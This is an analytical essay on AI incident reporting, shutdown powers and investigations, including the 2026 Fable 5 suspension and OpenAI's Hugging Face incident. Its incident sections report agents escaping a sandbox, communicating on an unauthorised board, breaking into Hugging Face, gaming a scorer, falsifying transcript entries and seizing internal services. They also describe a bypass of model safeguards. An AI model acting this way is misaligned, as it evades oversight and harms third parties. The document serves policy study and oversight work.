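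The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected even to SB 53, complaining that it made developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The Chamber's objection is stronger against expensive duties than against requirements to publish a document and occasionally file a report.

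Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell raised the opposite concern, that people who profit from delay can always ask for more evidence, and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to make the danger look uncertain. But like the European Environment Agency's case studies, these examples all involve dangers that proved real, so they can't show how often a demand for more evidence is sensible.

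Both sides can accept rules that produce evidence. A state can require testing before release, make developers disclose the results, collect records of harm afterwards, and protect outside researchers whom companies might otherwise ban for probing their models. Lawmakers can also decide in advance what they will do if a test shows a particular danger. People who disagree about whether the danger is real can still agree on such a plan, because each side expects the evidence to support its view.

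SB 53's opening clauses endorse this approach and refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", but its incident rules do much less to build one. If a model helped to kill 50 people, the government would probably hear about it without a report. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that the deception category requires a report only once a developer has established that a model was deceptive and that the risk had risen, although reporting is meant to uncover such things.

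Newsom changed his position when evidence arrived. In September 2026, after several incidents in which agents left their test environments, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a shutdown system (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also asked how to make more loss-of-control incidents reportable. Someone who favours waiting could say that the state responded once it had evidence, but the response came two years after the veto, and it was partly luck that the first serious incidents did limited damage.

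### When a report should come before harm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined which events should be passed up to higher authorities. They found that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. All four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU law involve harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Every category in SB 53 except deception also involves harm.

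Their criticism of SB 53 is slightly too mild. They quote a definition from the law's whistleblower section, which counts a theft of weights if it damages property. The definition that governs companies' reports leaves out property damage, so it covers even fewer thefts.

They propose acting before harm when three conditions hold together:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
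- No single organisation can see both the dangerous event and the harm that follows.

The last condition describes many AI incidents. A developer may see its model explain how to make a weapon without knowing what the user does next, and the police may find the weapon without knowing about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues would therefore treat three events as urgent whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. Similarly, the World Health Organization already requires countries to report any case of smallpox at once, however few people are ill.

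They tested their scheme on ten incidents. It recommended international coordination for five, a milder alert for two, and no international response for three. The exercise did not test SB 53 or the AI Act, and their conclusions about those come from reading the laws. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every AI risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. One of the three cases with no recommended response was an allegation that OpenAI had failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the scheme's first test because AI had not caused the attack, although a report might have been valuable.

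Requiring that severe harm be likely suits an international emergency response but is too strict for an ordinary report. In the earlier example, harm that is hard to repair leaves a loss of 900 after review. Suppose a report takes staff time worth 0.01 and allows officials to prevent one hundredth of that loss, or 9. The report is then worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for the six-month pause. A legislature could therefore reasonably require reports even when the evidence is far too weak to justify a pause.

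Even reports that are easy to write can become a burden if there are too many. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a brief notice first and details later, and letting developers group less urgent events into periodic reports.

#### Harm that builds up slowly

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident, so many small harms do not count as a catastrophe, whatever their total. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That problem has no identifiable starting conversation, and it is not clear how much of it the chatbot causes.

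Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. An AI company could measure how often worrying conversations occur and report an unusual rise. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. This method would also miss harm that was already too common when measurement began.

### What happened in Europe

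GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The law in California, where OpenAI is based, did not require a notification. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, so officials may have to rely on the company's account.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena expected the EU to start enforcing its AI Act soon and its AI Office to begin receiving information useful to American officials. The Act allows the EU to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. That could help the United States while its own reporting laws remain narrow, but American safety officials would then depend on a foreign regulator for information about American companies.

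### Who can stop a system that is already running?

A report is useful only if someone can act on it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied how often people stopped harmful AI systems and what the law said about stopping them. Two language models from different companies independently classified about 1,400 incidents, using rules Perez had set beforehand. The models classified roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis as cases where no one stopped the system.

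The models also classified what was missing when somebody could have stopped the system but did not. For false information and economic or social harm, it was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act, while for physical harm and agents it was mostly the technical means to stop the system. A law that gives officials the power to shut down an agent may therefore achieve little unless it also requires developers to build a way to do so.

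The 80% figure is somewhat uncertain. Using two models reduces the effect of errors specific to one, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove them right. The models also had to classify whether a stop had been possible, and people with full access to the facts might dispute those classifications. If a company quietly withdrew a product and the incident record leaves this out, a model may wrongly count the incident as having no stop. Even if the records omitted half of all stops, about 60% of the incidents would still have had none.

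A collection of incidents may also leave out harm that someone prevented early. The figure therefore describes harm that people noticed and recorded, not the chance that a dangerous system will go unstopped. Nor does it show that stopping the system would have been right in every case, since switching off a useful system can do harm too.

Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. A government could therefore order a halt without any legal conditions for restarting the system. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to use export controls.

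Federal lawmakers have noticed the gap and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but by early October Congress had not created a federal system for stopping AI. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" is misleading, because an agent can run in several places at once and stopping it in one may leave it active in another. A workable law would have to specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, and in which of those places.

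### California's proposals of November 2026

The recommendations Newsom had ordered appeared in mid-November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out a plan for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and wider incident reporting. The state could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident.

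A shorter deadline will not help if the incident is not reportable, so the wider definition matters more. Independent testing also depends on who chooses the tester. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Newsom had already signed two laws in September on standards for AI auditors and a public register of them, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

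The most important proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says this would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people will lose control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect at once. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

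This would combine a pause with a review before anyone was hurt, but officials would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. A developer might end that danger by switching off one group of agents without repairing the underlying fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a better condition for the 737 MAX in 2020, when it required specific repairs and tests before flights resumed.

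California's officials do not yet have this power. The recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. The federal government could also resist a new state law, since President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

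## The US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government in effect used the kind of shutdown power that California's officials later proposed. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models because someone had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Nobody had shown that the weakness had harmed anyone. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, and the more widely available one stayed offline for 19 days. The order stopped people from using the models, but Anthropic's research continued.

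### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave 12 companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies were to repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic later added about 40 more American firms.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, so that someone who got slightly past them would only get answers to harmless requests.

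A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government was warned of the release several times and did not object. US officials had also helped to test the safeguards.

### From a phone call to a worldwide withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the workaround to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor.

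At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
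|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Government allows access for approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back online worldwide | Back online, with talks continuing about access for more partners |

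### How serious was the weakness?

Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the government's reasons are known mostly from what officials and advisers said elsewhere. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access itself.

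Officials also worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

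Anthropic objected on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every bypass, and argued that withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

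Later tests mostly supported Anthropic's factual claims. The most worrying result in Amazon's report was a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at the company's request, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

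Amazon's bypass of the classifiers was harmless, but officials may reasonably have feared that a similar method would unlock the hacking abilities the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic answered that the researchers had only reached the safety margin. Thousands of hours of testing before the launch had produced no method that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, and nobody had found one by the end of June. This is fairly good evidence for Anthropic's view, though it can't rule out a method that nobody had tried.

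The dispute over the partner list is a better explanation than the bypass for why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had looser safeguards, so they had no need to get around Fable 5's.

### Export law as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence to export something. Officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

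Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied his restrictions to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

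It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

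The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because customers can use the model's answers to train a rival. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished software, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but also doubts that remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

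No court has ruled on the question, so it remains open for the next developer that receives such a letter. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

### What the June executive order allows

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days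 before other trusted partners received it.

That part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still require an export licence without breaking the order. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that early discussions of the order included suggestions to ban foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

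The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's process. Developers can still refuse, but the June suspension showed them that the government may respond by restricting their models.

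### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

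CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the go-ahead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official's objection that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models after refusing a request.

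The 13-day wait between GPT-5.6's preview and its public launch was much less disruptive than the suspension of Anthropic's models, because customers had not yet built anything that depended on GPT-5.6. Officials could also test the model before millions of people had it. The wait was the better precaution, although the government again did not publish what the tests had to show.

### What the 19 days achieved

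Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation. None of them required the models to be offline, though Anthropic might have promised less without the pressure.

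If attackers could get the same help from other models, blocking it in Fable 5 removed little danger. With the figures from the earlier example of hard-to-repair harm, a 19-day stop is a loss of about 0.6, and a real danger is a loss of 900. A stop that removes 30% of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds about 0.2%. If it removes only 1%, the chance must exceed about 7%. The real thresholds would be higher because customers were already using Fable 5.

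A suspension of two or three days would have been easier to defend. On 12 June officials had a worrying report from a credible company about a model with exceptional hacking ability, and they could not be sure how much the bypass let users do. They needed time to try the technique on more dangerous tasks and on other companies' models. Once those tests showed nothing unusual, officials had little reason to keep Fable 5 offline. If they still wanted the bypass blocked, Anthropic could have sent every security question to an older model until the new classifier was ready.

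### What users and defenders lost

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos says the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Others feared that developers would try to avoid the same restrictions by removing abilities that defenders rely on.

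Defenders' immediate loss came mainly from the suspension of Mythos 5, because Fable 5 already blocked much security work. Mythos 5's partners lost access to it for at least two weeks. They could still use older models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, so they lost the ability to find only those flaws that Mythos 5 alone would catch. Nobody seems to have counted how many flaws went unrepaired as a result. A LessWrong commentary, *The Once and Future Fable 4*, claims that even the NSA lost access to Mythos.

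Other customers had to deal with the interruption immediately. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find any internal tools and customer services that sent requests to the two models, and to redirect or disable those tools and services.

The order also interfered with some research without stopping it. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use either model until 26 June, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include the people needed to fix the problem.

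### A published trigger and a way back

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that, under the letter, the restrictions would last until the department revised or cancelled them. Six days later, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide. Their questions suggest that even legislators who followed AI closely did not know what it would take to lift the order.

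Anthropic may not have known what evidence would be enough either. Officials reportedly began by insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. They eventually accepted a classifier that stopped one technique in over 99% of cases. When Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, he wrote that suitable safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change his mind. It was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Perez praises the staged return as structured and dependent on evidence. It was better than restoring everything at once, but it did not show other developers what evidence they would need.

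Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two and higher on the third, since Anthropic called it relatively simple. The proposal does not yet specify what total score should lead to a model's withdrawal. The government should set that level, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

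A published trigger for suspending a model might be a bypass that gives the public dangerous help they cannot get from any other available model. CAISI could check this by giving the same tasks to several models, which would probably take days at most. If Anthropic's results are right, Amazon's report would not have met that standard, and Fable 5 would have stayed online or returned within the week. The condition for restoring a model could be that CAISI repeats the attack and close variations of it without getting the dangerous help.

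A fixed trigger could be too slow if attackers were already using a bypass, and it might not cover a danger that nobody had thought to list. Officials would still need the power to stop a model on suspicion. Congress could let them do so for 72 hours and require them to show that the bypass meets the trigger before extending the stop.

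## The review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. Afterwards, OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done, but not how its staff had handled the warnings.

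### What staff noticed before the break-in

Most of these dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
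| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The people who noticed each sign knew only part of what was happening. On 27 June the on-call staff correctly identified where the activity came from, but they did not treat it as a reason to stop. On 5 July responders took the danger more seriously. They repaired the flaw the agents had used, and OpenAI paused some tests. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Agents reached the internet again the day after tests resumed.

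The near miss that TWA's pilots never heard about in 1974 had happened at another airline, whereas at OpenAI the warning only had to be passed from one team to another.

OpenAI had also received a more general warning. In May METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation. July's events fit both conclusions fairly well. The study could not have justified stopping any particular test, but it was a good reason to take the sighting in late May seriously.

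Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a summary released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have helped. It already used them to read the written reasoning that many of its models produce as they work, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the hindsight of this incident.

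### How the two companies found the cause

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models on its site. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, and did not know which company's model was responsible.

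The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own test environment, where agents had by then gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that two of these matched credentials it had already replaced, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same incident.

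OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed its part. The agents had been under OpenAI's control throughout, but the company took a week after the break-in ended to connect them with it. If Hugging Face had said nothing until it knew who the attacker was, OpenAI would have had less information to compare with its own evidence.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. Security leaders had complained about the same problem with safeguards during the Fable 5 suspension.

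### Three people, six days

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and others to check its technical findings. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

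OpenAI chose the period the reviewers would examine, from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records they saw were from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. The researchers' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. In return, METR could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted in the text.

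#### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The researchers also revised the explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI had said that its models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the researchers found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they attacked the other company because they believed that an automatic scorer would detect the cheating, which it did not check for.

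Given this finding, OpenAI could address the agents' main motive more directly by removing impossible tasks, or by rewarding a model for reporting that it cannot complete one. Protecting the answers would not have removed that motive. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken.

People disagree about how deceptive the agents were. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in the Guardian that the agents aimed both to cheat and to hide it. Greenblatt (2026) writes in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Both can be true, because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer. But an agent that learns to falsify evidence for a scorer may also make that evidence less reliable for people.

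At least 7% of the transcripts (the records of what each agent did and thought) contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the researchers found were small and easy to spot. They found no successful attempt to erase evidence afterwards, but could not rule one out, because agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems after 13 July and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. AI investigators may therefore need records that agents cannot access.

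#### An analyst that had taken part

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. If they averaged a million words, three people each reading 120,000 words a day would need about ten years to finish. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The researchers checked samples by hand and found mistakes. An analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The researchers saw no sign that Sol was lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had been.

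The main numbers are probably sound, since they depend largely on counting messages and identifying their senders. The accounts of why agents acted as they did are less certain. A second analysis by an unrelated model, even a weaker one, would have helped, because people could then have read the passages where the two models disagreed. Hugging Face had shown that a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending sensitive records elsewhere.

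### A good precedent, or a review controlled by its subject?

METR called the review "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI had no legal duty to allow it, and became more open as the work went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided records of more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The published account embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that its right to remove information did not protect it from criticism of its models.

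Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They report Greenblatt saying that the researchers' understanding changed greatly during the last visit, when they had fuller data. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the public might have received a much less accurate account, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to provide more.

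The limits on what the researchers could study were more serious than the limits on their data. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or how well the company had investigated and repaired the problem. The message boards that agents used in May were also out of scope. As a result, no independent party has published an assessment of the three missed warnings, and the public knows about them mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them. The review was useful on the models but did not examine the company's decisions, whereas an aviation investigation can also cover the decisions of the airline and the regulator.

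METR also acknowledged pressure to maintain good relations with AI companies, which its work depends on. The researchers knew that a harsh account might discourage other developers from allowing outside investigations. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions but not their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt their honesty, but needing permission for the next investigation weakens an investigator's position.

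Cotra herself said that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena, like Senator Markey, want a federal investigator that can compel evidence. The investigator would open an investigation only when an event met a clear criterion, and the law would protect confidential information. It could work with experts such as METR. This would keep the technical skill of the August investigation, but OpenAI would no longer choose the questions.

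US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

### METR's proposal and the 44 earlier incidents

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which companies would record every case of agents clearly acting against people's intentions and would investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or closely review those investigations, and would try to establish how training produced the behaviour and whether the company's planned repairs would remove the cause.

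| What METR proposes | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had locked away the main model |
| Full records of the incident | Most of the relevant records, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins in training were out of scope |
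| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The missing work on training matters most for preventing another incident. OpenAI studied this itself and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This explanation is plausible, but the outside researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

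A full investigation of every incident would be impractical. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five cases, the deception might have gone undetected even if the user had looked more closely.

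These 44 cases do not show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published safety documents, probably in part because Anthropic described such behaviour in more detail than its competitors did. METR also left out many less interesting examples from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

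The list does support the narrower conclusion that developers had good reason by the spring to monitor agents during tests as well as in ordinary use. No agent on it had managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case. Monitoring prevents much less research than a pause does, and OpenAI already had the technology.

### The dismissed researchers

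Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

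OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

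The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breach in enough detail for anyone to check, and the researchers may not know everything OpenAI found. Either way, the dispute could make future investigations harder, because employees who aren't sure what they can safely tell an investigator will probably say less. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a letter in which the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

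An AI company could separate investigation from blame, as aviation does, by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its staff may share. The company could then cite the rule if someone broke it, and would find it harder to use confidentiality as a pretext if nobody had.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

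Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in a few categories set beforehand, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. But METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish.

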